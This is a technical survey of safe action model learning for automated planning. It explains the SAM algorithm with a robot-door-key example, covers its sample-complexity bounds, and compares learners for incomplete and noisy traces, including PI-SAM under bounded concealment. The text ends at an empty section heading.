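# Safe action model learning under partial observability, stochastic effects and multiple agents

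## Action models, safety and the SAM algorithm

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Most planners need an action model, which describes when each action can be taken and what it changes. People usually write these models by hand in a formal language such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which is slow and error-prone. In action model learning, an algorithm instead derives the model from records of past activity, such as the logs of a robot that a human operator steered.

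A plan made with a wrong learned model can fail partway through. Often that is tolerable, because the agent can correct its model and plan again, as a robot might after finding a door locked. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered settings where an execution failure is too harmful or the agent cannot replan, such as a team of nano-robots delivering a drug inside a human body. Such an agent cannot explore either, because an exploratory action might fail, so it has only recordings of plans that worked. Safe action model learning studies how to derive, from those recordings alone, a model conservative enough that every plan made with it also works in the real domain. Because the model is conservative, the planner misses some plans that would have worked, and much of the theory concerns how many recordings are needed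 to reduce that loss to an acceptable level.

The basic algorithm is Safe Action Model learning (SAM). Its name and general form come from *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021).

### A robot, a door and a key

In a simple example domain, a robot is in a corridor outside a closed room. A key hangs in the corridor, and there is a lamp. Four facts describe the situation: has-key (the robot holds the key), door-open, inside (the robot is in the room) and lamp-on. Each is a fluent, a fact that is true or false in each state. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so this domain has eight literals, including has-key and ¬has-key. A state assigns true or false to every fluent, so there are sixteen possible states.

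The robot has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| take-key | ¬inside | has-key |
| open-door | has-key | door-open |
| enter | door-open, ¬inside | inside |

The preconditions of an action a, written pre(a), are the literals that must hold before the action, and its effects, eff(a), are the literals that it makes true. The action is applicable in a state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state contains eff(a) and every literal of s that eff(a) does not negate. The lamp does not appear in the preconditions or effects of any action here.

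A planning problem consists of a start state and a goal, which is a set of literals. Suppose the robot starts outside without the key, with the door closed and the lamp on, and the goal is to be inside. The sequence take-key, open-door, enter is a plan for this problem. A trace (the papers mostly call it a "trajectory") lists the states and actions in order: first state, take-key, second state, open-door, and so on to the last state. A transition is one step of a trace, made up of the state before, the action and the state after. The learner receives transitions like these, with the actions' names, but not the table.

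### What makes a model safe

Write M* for the real action model and M for a learned one. M is safe if, for every state s and every action a that M allows in s, two things hold:

1. a is really applicable in s, so M* allows it too;
2. M and M* give exactly the same next state.

A plan made with a safe model reaches the goal when executed, which can be proved by induction on its steps. The first action is applicable and leads to the predicted state, so the second action starts in the state the planner expected, and so on up to the goal.

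Neither condition is enough alone. A model with the correct effects but no preconditions fits any trace that the real domain could produce, as Juba and colleagues point out, yet it allows open-door when the robot has no key, so a plan that begins with that action can fail at its first step. If a model has the correct preconditions but wrongly includes switching on the lamp as an effect of open-door, every step of its plans can be carried out, but a plan that relies on open-door to achieve lamp-on leaves the lamp off. Missing effects do as much damage as invented ones. If the door swung shut behind the robot and the model left that out, a plan to enter and come straight back would fail at the closed door.

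"Safe" therefore means that the model's predictions hold, which is narrower than "harmless". In reinforcement learning, the word often refers to keeping some measure of danger below a threshold. The second condition connects the two notions. Juba (2024) notes in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that because the predicted and real states are identical, any further constraint a planner respects in the model, such as never leaving the door open, also holds during execution. Such constraints must be specified separately.

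### Three rules

SAM rests on three inferences from a single transition:

- **Rule 1, not a precondition.** A literal that was false before the action is not one of its preconditions, since the action went ahead without it.
- **Rule 2, not an effect.** A literal that is false after the action is not one of its effects.
- **Rule 3, must be an effect.** A literal that was false before and is true after is an effect, since nothing else could have changed it.

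SAM starts with a model in which every literal is a precondition of every action and no action has effects. No action is applicable in this model, because each requires contradictory literals such as has-key and ¬has-key, and an action that never occurs in the traces stays unusable. SAM then goes through the transitions, deleting preconditions by Rule 1 and adding effects by Rule 3. It does not need Rule 2 here because the list of effects starts out empty. Rule 2 becomes useful when a change could have several causes.

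Here is the run for open-door on three transitions:

| Transition | State before | State after | Preconditions left | Effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | all eight literals | none |
| 1 | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, lamp-on | has-key, door-open, ¬inside, lamp-on | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, lamp-on | door-open |
| 2 | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, ¬lamp-on | has-key, door-open, ¬inside, ¬lamp-on | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside | door-open |
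| 3 | has-key, door-open, ¬inside, ¬lamp-on | the same | has-key, ¬inside | door-open |

After the first transition, the model allows open-door only in the exact state where the robot performed it. The second transition shows that the lamp is irrelevant. In the third, the robot turns the key in a door that is already open, so the door need not be closed. The unnecessary precondition ¬inside remains because the robot never used the key from inside the room. A planner with this model will never propose a plan that fails, but it will not find the plan in which a robot shut in the room with the key lets itself out.

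The learned model is always safe, and the proof is short. Rule 1 deletes only literals that the action demonstrably does not need, so the learned preconditions include all the real ones and the first condition holds. Rule 3 adds only real effects, but the model may still lack a real effect l. In that case, l was true after every recorded occurrence of the action, and it was also true before each one, because no recorded transition shows it becoming true. Rule 1 therefore never deleted l, which remains among the learned preconditions. Wherever the model allows the action, l already holds and the real action leaves it true, so the two next states agree. For example, from the third transition alone, SAM would learn that open-door has no effects but requires the door to be open already.

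Stern and Juba presented the same idea as a pair of bounds. The real preconditions lie between the empty set and the set of literals common to all observed states before the action. The real effects lie between the set of literals seen to change and the set of literals common to all observed states after the action. A safe model takes the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects.

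Juba and colleagues proved that no learner can be less strict than SAM and still be safe. If a literal survives among SAM's preconditions for an action, it was true every time the action occurred in the traces, so a model that requires the literal fits those traces equally well. A learner that dropped the literal would be unsafe if that model were the real one.

SAM's model is thus the most cautious of all the models that fit the traces. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) computes both this model and the most optimistic one, called the complete model. If a real plan exists, the complete model contains one too, but the plans it produces may fail. Only records of failed attempts, which SAM does not use, can change the complete model. In the example, the three transitions still allow open-door to have no preconditions. If a robot outside the room without the key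 then tries to open the door and fails, has-key must be a real precondition, because it is the only remaining candidate that was false at the time. The true set of preconditions then lies between {has-key} and {has-key, ¬inside}.

### Approximate completeness

The safety proof does not depend on the number of traces, so safety holds after one trace or even none. More traces only make the model less strict, which lets the planner solve more problems. No finite number of traces guarantees that the planner will solve all of them, because an action might never appear in the traces.

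Stern and Juba therefore set a statistical target, as in "probably approximately correct" learning. The problems come independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, which can be any distribution. A planning program or a human expert solves each problem, and the learner gets m recorded traces but need not be told the goals. The learned model is approximately complete if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the traces, it fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems from the same distribution.

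If future problems stop resembling past ones, the rate at which the planner fails to find plans may be much higher than ε, but the plans it does find still work.

For a domain with |A| actions and |F| fluents, SAM reaches this target with

m ≥ (1/ε)((2 ln 3)|A||F| + ln(1/δ))

traces. The number grows linearly with the number of actions times the number of fluents, and in inverse proportion to ε. Juba and colleagues derived it by counting models. Call a model inadequate if a fresh trace has a chance greater than ε of containing a step that the model forbids. SAM never forbids a step that it has seen, so it can return a given inadequate model only if all m traces happened to avoid the forbidden steps, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). For each pair of an action and a fluent, the preconditions may contain the fluent, its negation or neither, and so may the effects. That makes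 at most 3^(2|A||F|) models altogether. The chance that SAM returns any inadequate one is then at most 3^(2|A||F|) · e^(−εm), and requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

An adequate model is good enough because it is likely to keep a new problem solvable. Each problem from the distribution has a solution of the kind that the recorded traces show. With probability at least 1 − ε, the learned model allows every step of that solution. Because the model is also safe, it predicts every state correctly, so the solution is a valid plan in the learned model too. The planner may find a different plan, and it still needs enough computing time to find any.

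A planner may report "no plan" for a problem that has a solution. Stern and Juba used Bayes' rule to calculate what share of these reports are wrong when some problems are unsolvable. If half of all problems are solvable and ε is 0.1, up to 9% of the reports are wrong. If 90% are solvable, up to 47% are wrong. When the traces come from a planner that gives up on hard problems, the guarantee covers only the kind of problems that planner could solve.

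### The bound in numbers

To compare the bounds of different algorithms, this report uses a reference domain with 5 actions and 10 fluents, and sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula then gives (109.9 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 1,130 traces. The first term, which depends on the size of the domain, accounts for nearly all of the total. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 40 traces, while halving ε doubles the total.

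Stern and Juba's original 2017 theorem has a different form, (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)), where |X| is the number of variables and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. With ten true-or-false variables it gives 1,223 traces, close to the later figure. Its proof allows d possible preconditions per variable but omits the option of having none. Including that option gives a requirement of 1,173 traces in the reference domain, still within the published bound. The 2021 bound is higher than necessary because its proof includes effects in the count, although only preconditions determine whether a model is adequate. Leaving the effects out would reduce it to about 580 traces. The constants in these bounds depend on the details of the proof, but in 2026 Mordoch, Karat and colleagues proved in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*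 that no safe learner can improve on the growth rate by more than a constant factor.

In practice, SAM has needed far less data than the bound requires. Juba and colleagues ran it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition and recovered the exact model from one trace in eleven of them and from two traces in the twelfth. The bound has to cover the least helpful distribution of problems, whereas one long trace in a benchmark domain shows each action many times in varied states. The experimenters could also stop as soon as the learned model matched the real one, which a user without the real model cannot do.

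### Lifting

SAM needs few traces partly because it learns lifted actions, which have parameters, as in open-door(?robot, ?door, ?key). What it learns from one robot at one door applies to every other robot and door of the same types. In a small delivery domain from Juba and colleagues, SAM can learn about a truck's move from B to C by observing a move from A to B, while the 2017 algorithm treats these as unrelated actions and has to observe both. In the bound, the product |A||F| is replaced by the number of ways in which the actions' parameters can fill the fluents' parameters. The bound no longer depends on the number of objects, and the delivery domain needs 324 traces at ε = δ = 0.05. To generalise in this way, SAM has to translate objects back into parameters, so it assumes injective binding, meaning that each parameter within an action stands for a different object. Without this assumption,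 the translation can be ambiguous. If wipe(?x, ?y) means that robot ?x wipes robot ?y, and a robot wipes itself and ends up wet, the trace does not show whether the action makes ?x wet, ?y wet or both. An extended version, E-SAM, keeps track of such alternatives and allows the action only where they make no difference, but its translation into PDDL can grow exponentially.

### What SAM takes for granted

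These guarantees hold only if preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, the recorded values are correct, and the traces label each transition with the right action. Juba regards the need for labels as a serious restriction. Without them, each transition might be a separate action, and a safe learner can only memorise the transitions it has seen. The basic algorithm also does not handle conditional effects, such as an allergic reaction that a drug causes only in patients with one rare blood type. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, extended SAM to these effects and proved that the number of traces needed can be exponential unless the number of literals in a condition is limited in advance.

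The rules depend on three other assumptions. First, traces must record every fluent in every state, because Rules 1 and 3 compare these values. Second, effects must be deterministic. If an action could work one time and fail the next, a literal that is false afterwards might still be one of its effects, which would contradict Rule 2. Third, only one agent can act at a time, so that a change between two states has only one possible cause. Later algorithms in the SAM family drop these assumptions, generally one at a time.

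## Learning from incomplete or noisy traces without a safety guarantee

SAM compares the value of every fluent before and after an action, but real traces often lack some of these values, for instance when a camera cannot see the robot's gripper. A fluent is masked in a state if the trace does not give its value there. Masking differs from noise, where the trace gives a wrong value. Several learners that predate SAM accept masked values, but they look for models that fit the traces, which is a weaker requirement than safety.

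### One trace, several models

Suppose the robot takes the key and opens the door, but the recorder misses the state between the two actions:

| Moment | has-key | door-open | inside | lamp-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | false | false | false | true |
| after take-key | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| after open-door | true | true | false | true |

Two fluents, has-key and door-open, have become true. Each could be an effect of take-key, open-door or both, which gives nine combinations for these two effects alone. In the correct one, take-key produces has-key and open-door produces door-open. In another, take-key produces both and open-door does nothing.

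A model with the second combination reproduces the trace. But if the learner knows the action enter from other traces, a planner using this model will propose take-key followed by enter, and the robot will stop at a closed door. Le, Juba and Stern (2024) point out in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* that a trace of this kind proves only that at least one of the actions achieved the literal. Another trace with the door still closed after take-key would show which action opens it, but without such a trace the learner can only guess which model is right.

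### SLAF: keeping every model that fits

*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) presents Simultaneous Learning and Filtering (SLAF), which keeps every pair of an action model and a current state that could have produced the observations so far, rather than guessing. When the agent acts, SLAF updates the state in each pair to the one that pair's model predicts. When an observation arrives, SLAF discards the pairs whose state contradicts it.

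In Amir and Chang's example, an agent stands before a locked door with three keys and does not know which one fits, so there are three candidate models, one for each key. The agent tries the first key. The door is now unlocked under the first model and still locked under the other two. If the agent sees that the door is unlocked, it keeps only the first model. Otherwise, it keeps the other two.

Listing the pairs explicitly can take space that grows as 2^(2^n) for n fluents, or 2^1024 for only ten, so SLAF stores them as a logical formula that is true for exactly the pairs that remain possible. The formula is built from statements of the form "if G holds now, then F holds after action a". If actions have no conditional effects and always succeed, as in an expert's recordings, SLAF can process T steps in time proportional to T²·n, or T·n if every fluent is observed often enough. For less restricted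 actions, even deciding whether one clause follows from the formula is coNP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

For the trace with the missing state, SLAF would keep all nine combinations, and a program would still have to extract a plan from them before acting. Amir and Chang mention a program that finds potential plans with a satisfiability solver, which searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. A potential plan works in at least one surviving model, whereas a safe plan must work in all of them. The formula holds enough information for the stricter test, since a solver can also check whether all the surviving models share a property. SLAF does not specify which test to use.

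### FAMA: building one model that fits

FAMA, which Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia (2019) presented in *Learning action models with minimal observability*, returns a single model. It turns the learning task into a planning problem with two kinds of actions. Building actions add a precondition or an effect to the model. Validating actions replay the traces using those preconditions and effects. The goal is to replay every trace from its first state to its last, matching all the recorded values along the way. An ordinary planner solves this problem, and the building actions in its solution define the learned model.

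For the trace above, one solution adds has-key to the effects of take-key and door-open to the effects of open-door, then replays the two actions. Another adds both effects to take-key. Both solutions add two effects and replay the trace, so the planner has no basis for selecting the correct one.

FAMA can also handle traces with missing actions, because the planner may insert unrecorded actions during the replay. At minimum, it needs the first and last state of each trace. The other learners that Aineto and colleagues surveyed all required the complete sequence of actions, including ARMS, an influential earlier system that turns traces into weighted constraints and looks for a model that maximizes the total weight of the constraints satisfied. SAM cannot use traces with missing actions either.

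The case for this approach is strong when failure is acceptable. Aineto and colleagues stress that FAMA needs far fewer traces than typical machine learning methods, and it always returns a model if one fits. By contrast, Le and colleagues observe that if one fluent is masked in every state, no safe model can allow any action, because the learner can never rule out that an action requires the fluent to be true, or requires it to be false. FAMA would still produce a model, and the hidden fluent might well not matter.

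Caution also limits a learner when its records are complete. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) gave several learners 100 actions of experience in each of six domains. The extension of SAM to conditional effects solved nearly all the test problems in two domains, but only 10% in a third and none in a fourth, because its strict conditions required more data than it had. Their own learner, OHCAM, solved 70% and 96% in the two difficult domains. However, OHCAM had the advantage of choosing its own experiments, some of which fail, while SAM is meant for agents that cannot risk a failed action.

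The drawback of FAMA's approach is that the model it learns can be wrong without any sign of it. In most of the ten benchmark domains that Le and colleagues used, FAMA's models allowed some steps that were impossible in the real domain.

### What one wrong value does to SAM

SAM, SLAF and FAMA all assume that every recorded value is correct. Le and colleagues consider this reasonable in video games and in warehouses with reliable sensors. Elsewhere, sensors make mistakes. A wrong value does far more harm than a missing one, because a conservative learner treats it as proof of how an action works.

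After the three transitions in the earlier example, SAM had reduced the preconditions of open-door to has-key and ¬inside. Now a fourth trace arrives, in which the robot takes the key and opens the door. In the state between the two actions, the sensor fails to detect the key and records has-key as false. The next state shows it as true again. SAM draws two false conclusions about open-door:

- has-key was false before the action, so it is not a precondition (Rule 1);
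- has-key went from false to true, so it is an effect (Rule 3).

In the new model, any robot outside the room can open the door, and doing so gives it a key. A planner will send a robot without a key straight to the door, and the plan will fail at its first step. If the sensor had recorded nothing instead of "false", a learner that ignores masked values would have lost one piece of evidence and kept its model intact.

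Later traces cannot restore a true precondition that noise has removed, and they may remove others. In the update rule that Aineto and Scala give for the most cautious model, the new set of preconditions is the intersection of the old set with the recorded state, and an intersection never restores a literal. If each recorded value is wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, a true precondition survives k recorded uses of its action with probability 0.99^k. That is 90% for ten uses, 37% for a hundred and practically zero for a thousand. SAM, which is safe after any number of noise-free traces, therefore becomes almost certain to be unsafe as noisy traces accumulate.

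An error can sometimes be detected because two traces contradict each other. In the fourth trace, take-key seems to leave the robot without a key, and a correct recording of the same action from the same state would contradict that. One of the two traces must then be wrong, but the contradiction does not identify which. Keeping all possible models does not protect against the error either. After the misread key, SLAF would discard every pair in which the robot holds the key, including the real one.

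If any observed value can be wrong, a learner that requires certainty can never delete a precondition, because the observation that contradicts it might be an error. Its model would then allow no actions. With noisy traces, a learner can at best produce a model that is probably correct, and to do that it has to weigh observations against one another.

### NOLAM: weighing the evidence

Learners of this kind date back at least to *Action-Model Acquisition from Noisy Plan Traces* (Zhuo and Kambhampati, 2013), which estimates the correct traces behind the noisy ones along with the model. *Learning Action Models from Plan Traces with Disordered Actions, Parallel Actions* (Zhuo, Peng and Kambhampati, 2019) handles states that are both incomplete and noisy, and actions recorded in the wrong order, by searching for the model that best explains the traces.

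*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) presents a more recent example, NOLAM. It represents each observation, possible precondition and possible effect as a random variable in a probabilistic graphical model, which describes how the variables depend on one another. It then calculates the posterior probability that a literal is a precondition or an effect of an action, given the traces. The final action model is either the most probable one or a random sample from the posterior.

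As a simplified example, suppose the sensor is wrong 5% of the time and reads has-key as true before 19 uses of open-door and as false before one. If has-key is a precondition, the single reading of false is an error, and the probability of this sequence is 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 1.9%. If it is not a precondition and the robot holds the key half the time, the probability is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The readings are therefore roughly 20,000 times more likely if has-key is a precondition, but SAM would have deleted it.

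But the result depends on how the robot behaves. If it carries the key 95% of the time, whether or not it needs to, the same readings have a probability of about 1.4% without the precondition, and the factor shrinks to 1.3. A slight preference for simple models would then be enough to drop has-key.

The most probable model can thus lack a real precondition, so NOLAM does not guarantee safety. In experiments, Lamanna and Serafini found that NOLAM's models were more accurate than those of competing methods and much more effective for solving new problems.

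### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent learners mostly specialise in one kind of defect. *Passive Algorithms*, part of the documentation for AMLGym, a software library for testing action model learners, lists SAM for fully observed traces, OffLAM (Lamanna, Serafini and three colleagues, 2025) for partially observed ones, and NOLAM and ROSAME for complete but noisy ones. It lists no algorithm for traces with both gaps and errors. Researchers are also still working on missing actions, as in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025).

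Other work starts from images, so the learner must also recognise the fluents. ROSAME-I, the image-based version of ROSAME, interprets each picture separately and then checks whether neighbouring interpretations agree with the action between them. A hidden object spoils the interpretation and makes the check unreliable. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, which instead generates whole sequences of states from the first picture onwards. It favours models whose sequences agree with the later pictures and with a full description of the last state. If the gripper is out of view when the robot picks up a block, a later picture can still reveal that the robot must have been holding it.

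Kikaj and colleagues tested both systems in six domains. For each pair of an action and a type of fluent, they checked whether the system had correctly classified the fluent as a precondition, an added or deleted effect, or not involved. The table gives the average number of correct answers:

| Pictures | NeSyAM, involved (of 90) | ROSAME-I, involved (of 90) | NeSyAM, all pairs (of 191) | ROSAME-I, all pairs (of 191) |
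|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 90.0 | 87.0 | 118.3 | 183.3 |
| random parts hidden | 88.3 | 61.3 | 124.7 | 107.7 |
| parts relevant to the action hidden | 89.3 | 68.0 | 113.7 | 127.0 |

NeSyAM identifies nearly all the fluents that play a role in an action, even when parts of the pictures are hidden, but it also assigns roles to many fluents that have none. With complete pictures, it recognised only about 28 of the 101 action-fluent pairs in which the fluent plays no role. Kikaj and colleagues attribute these errors to a limit of learning from successful actions. If a fluent is true before and after every recorded use of an action, the traces cannot show whether the action needs it. The same ambiguity arises in SAM with ¬inside, and SAM resolves it by always keeping the precondition. NeSyAM can also add a false effect, which makes the model predict wrong states.

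OHCAM, the learner of Jewett and colleagues, can learn from noisy observations. When a hypothesis makes a wrong prediction, OHCAM multiplies its probability by a penalty factor between 0 and 1, whereas a logical learner would eliminate it. The correct hypothesis can therefore regain probability after a few misreadings. A second penalty, applied for each added condition, keeps OHCAM from fitting complicated rules to random errors. In simulation, OHCAM's success rate fell only gradually as Jewett and colleagues corrupted more of the observations, while the success rate of SAM's extension to conditional effects dropped sharply.

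Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a robot arm with about 5% noise in perception and execution. OHCAM learned models from 250 recorded actions per domain, and these models solved all fifteen tasks, ten with magnetic blocks and five that involved cleaning a plate. With the model from the SAM extension, the planner found no plan for any of the block tasks. Noise can therefore make a conservative learner useless for planning as well as unsafe. OHCAM does not yet handle masked values, which they leave to future work.

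## PI-SAM: learning only from facts seen before and after an action

Le and colleagues adapted SAM to traces in which values may be missing but are never wrong. The simpler of their two algorithms, Partial Information SAM (PI-SAM), applies SAM's rules to a fluent only when the trace includes that fluent's value both before and after the action. Its models are as safe as SAM's, but it needs more traces, and the number depends on how values come to be missing.

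Le and colleagues describe the gaps with a masking function, which removes some of the values from a complete trace. The function leaves the actions, the number of states and the remaining values unchanged, but can otherwise follow any pattern. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (2023) distinguishes two causes of missing readings: a device can fail at random, or an agent may be unable to sense every aspect of the world at once. Juba and Mirka (2015), in *Lecture 24*, give an example of the second cause, in which a robot can tell whether a box is in its own room but receives no information about the other rooms. Whether a value is missing can also depend on the value itself. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, gives the example of a survey in which people with unusually high or low incomes are less likely to state them.

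In the planning task, an algorithm receives the list of fluents, the complete start state and the goal of a new problem, and masked traces of plans that solved other problems in the same domain. It must return a plan that works under the real action model, which it does not know. Only the traces have gaps. The agent does not need perfect sensors while it carries out the plan, because a safe model predicts every state along the way.

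### A fluent that no trace shows

A model fits a masked trace if it fits at least one way of filling the gaps. If no trace shows whether the lamp is on, the traces fit both a model in which open-door works only with the lamp on and one in which it works only with the lamp off. A safe learner may allow open-door only in states where it works in both models, and no such state exists. The same reasoning applies to every action, so a single fluent that is masked in every state rules out all of them.

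More traces do not help, and neither does knowing the state of the lamp in the new problem. Le and colleagues therefore conclude that no algorithm can guarantee a safe and useful model without some restriction on the masking. The traces contain no evidence that the lamp is irrelevant. A person would probably guess that it is and remove it from the list of fluents. The guess may well be right, but the safety of the plans would depend on it.

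Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, proved a more general result of this kind for logical rules. If violations of a rule are never visible in the data, a world where the rule always holds and one where it often fails can produce identical data, so no algorithm can distinguish them.

Some learners need no recorded states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*, identified conditions under which an algorithm can recover an equivalent domain from traces that contain only actions and some of their arguments. The impossibility result applies to learners that cannot rely on such conditions.

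### The algorithm

PI-SAM starts from the same model as SAM, in which every literal is a precondition and no action has effects. In each transition, it applies Rule 1 to delete preconditions and Rule 3 to add effects, using only the fluents whose values are visible both before and after the action. On fully observed traces, it does exactly what SAM does.

The next table repeats the three open-door transitions from which SAM learned the preconditions has-key and ¬inside, but with three values masked. T means true, F means false, and a question mark means masked. Each arrow leads from the state before the action to the state after it.

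| Transition | has-key | door-open | inside | lamp-on | Preconditions left | Effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T → T | F → T | F → F | ? → T | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, lamp-on, ¬lamp-on | door-open |
| 2 | T → T | F → ? | F → F | F → F | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, ¬lamp-on | door-open |
| 3 | T → T | T → ? | F → F | F → F | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, ¬lamp-on | door-open |

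After the first transition, the model does not allow open-door in any state, because it requires the lamp to be both on and off. The second transition removes the requirement that the lamp be on. In the third, the robot turns the key in an open door, so SAM dropped the requirement that the door be closed. PI-SAM keeps that requirement because the value of door-open is missing after the action. The final model allows the action only when the door is closed and the lamp is off.

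### Why the state after the action matters

Rule 1 refers only to the state before the action, but a learner that applied it without also requiring a visible value afterwards could produce an unsafe model.

Suppose the door swings shut behind the robot, so that enter has two effects, inside and ¬door-open. The traces contain only one transition with this action. Before the action, every value is visible: the robot is outside with the key, the door is open and the lamp is on. Afterwards, every value is visible except door-open.

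The literal ¬door-open was false before the action, so it is not a precondition. But if the learner deletes the literal for that reason, the model allows enter in the recorded state and lists inside as its only effect. Suppose the goal is for the robot to be inside with the door open. The planner will propose take-key, open-door, enter, and the model will predict that the door stays open. In reality, the robot ends up inside with the door closed. The model's preconditions are all sufficient, but it predicts the wrong state, which violates the second condition for safety.

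PI-SAM keeps both door-open and ¬door-open as preconditions of enter, so it does not allow the action yet. When a later transition shows the door open before the action and closed after it, PI-SAM deletes ¬door-open from the preconditions and adds it to the effects in the same step.

Because of this pairing, SAM's safety proof also applies to PI-SAM. In that proof, a real effect missing from the model does no harm, because it remains among the preconditions. The same holds for PI-SAM, which deletes a real effect l from the preconditions only at a transition where l is visibly false before the action and has a visible value afterwards. Since l is an effect, that value must be "true", so PI-SAM also adds l to the effects.

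The requirement discards some information that a learner could use safely. In the table above, the first transition shows that open-door makes door-open true. The action therefore cannot also make it false, and the learner could safely have dropped ¬door-open after the third transition. EPI-SAM, the other algorithm by Le and colleagues, combines evidence from different transitions in this way.

PI-SAM is fast and simple. It compares two values for each fluent in each transition, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of fluents. For example, 1,000 traces of 20 steps in a domain with ten fluents require 200,000 comparisons. PI-SAM outputs an ordinary action model that any classical planner can use.

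Treating each fluent separately also lets PI-SAM use much more of the data than the cruder method of discarding every transition with a missing value and running SAM on the rest. With ten fluents, a complete transition has twenty visible values. If each value is visible with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, only 12% of transitions are complete, but any given fluent is visible both before and after the action in 81% of transitions. At 30% visibility, about one transition in 29 billion is complete, but a given fluent is still visible both before and after in 9% of transitions.

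### Bounded concealment

To guarantee that PI-SAM eventually learns a useful model, Le and colleagues assume that the masking does not hide relevant evidence too consistently. This assumption, called η-bounded concealment, applies to every action a and every literal l that is not a precondition of a. It requires that whenever the agent takes action a in a state where l is false, the value of l's fluent is visible both before and after the action with probability at least η.

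The assumption covers every fluent at every step, despite the exception for preconditions. In every state, either a fluent or its negation is false, and the false one cannot be a precondition of the action the agent takes in that state. For example, has-key must sometimes be visible when the robot opens the door, or PI-SAM could never rule out that the action requires the robot *not* to hold the key.

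The assumption comes from a theory about learning to fill in missing information. In *Partial observability and learnability*, Michael (2010) considered an agent that receives incomplete examples and looks for rules that predict the hidden parts. Michael showed that it is enough to find rules that do not contradict the visible parts, because such rules are also fairly accurate about the hidden parts. Their guaranteed accuracy is "discounted" by an amount that depends on how adversarially the information is hidden. Michael's earlier paper, *Learning from Partial Observations*, introduced the underlying model, in which a random masking process removes values from each example.

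Juba restates the central theorem in slightly modified form. A masking process is at most (1 − η)-concealing for a set of rules if, whenever one of the rules is false, the visible values prove it false with probability at least η. If a rule is false in more than a fraction ε of cases, a random example then proves it false with probability at least εη, compared with ε when everything is visible. Juba also works out η for a process that hides each value independently with probability 1/2. A rule that mentions k facts is certain to be testable only if all k are visible, which has probability 1/2^k. PI-SAM needs to see a fluent's value both before and after the action, so its η under the same process would be 1/4.

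PI-SAM starts by accepting every rule of the form "l is true whenever the agent takes action a" and drops a rule only after seeing a counterexample. Juba calls this approach credulous. Each accepted rule adds a precondition, so being credulous about rules makes the model more cautious about actions. Seeing l false before a is enough to refute the rule, but Le and colleagues also require l's value to be visible after a because, as the self-closing door shows, PI-SAM cannot safely drop the precondition without it.

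### How many traces PI-SAM needs

Under η-bounded concealment, PI-SAM returns an approximately complete model if the number of traces is at least

m ≥ (1/(εη))((2 ln 3)|A||F| + ln(1/δ)).

This bound is SAM's divided by η, and its proof follows SAM's. A model is inadequate if a fresh trace has a chance greater than ε of containing a step that the model forbids or that makes a change the model does not predict. The proof starts with any inadequate model and a trace that contains such a step.

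If the model forbids the step, one of its preconditions was false when the action took place, so that literal is not a real precondition. By bounded concealment, its fluent is visible both before and after the action with probability at least η. If it is, PI-SAM permanently deletes the literal from the preconditions and can no longer return this model. If the model instead misses a change, some literal was false before the action and true after it. By the same assumption, both values are visible with probability at least η. If they are, PI-SAM permanently adds the literal to the effects and can no longer return the model.

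Each trace therefore eliminates the inadequate model with probability at least εη, so the model remains after all m traces with probability at most (1 − εη)^m ≤ e^(−εηm). The rest of SAM's proof, including its count of at most 3^(2|A||F|) models, applies unchanged and gives the bound.

With masking, there may be no transition that shows a fluent both before and after an action, in which case both of its literals remain preconditions. The formula for the number of models still covers this added outcome, because it allows for nine combinations of preconditions and effects for each pair of an action and a fluent, and PI-SAM can produce only eight.

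For the reference domain, the bound gives the following numbers if each value is visible independently with a fixed probability:

| Chance that a single value is visible | η | Traces (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1,130 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1,390 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 12,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 113,000 |

Occasional gaps thus raise the bound on the number of traces only slightly, but halving the visibility quadruples it. The theorem also uses the visibility of the least visible fluent for the whole domain. If nine fluents were always visible and the lamp only 10% of the time, the bound would still be 113,000 traces, although PI-SAM would learn everything unrelated to the lamp much sooner.

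A result by Ge and Juba suggests that masking unavoidably increases the number of examples needed. They considered the more basic task of accepting a rule if it is always true and rejecting it if it is false in more than a fraction ε of cases. When the masking is as severe as η permits, any method needs at least ln(1/(2δ))/(2εη) examples, or about 128 for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.09. This lower bound is for logical rules and independent examples, and it does not carry over directly to action models because the neighbouring states in a trace can provide information about a missing value.

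### Measured growth

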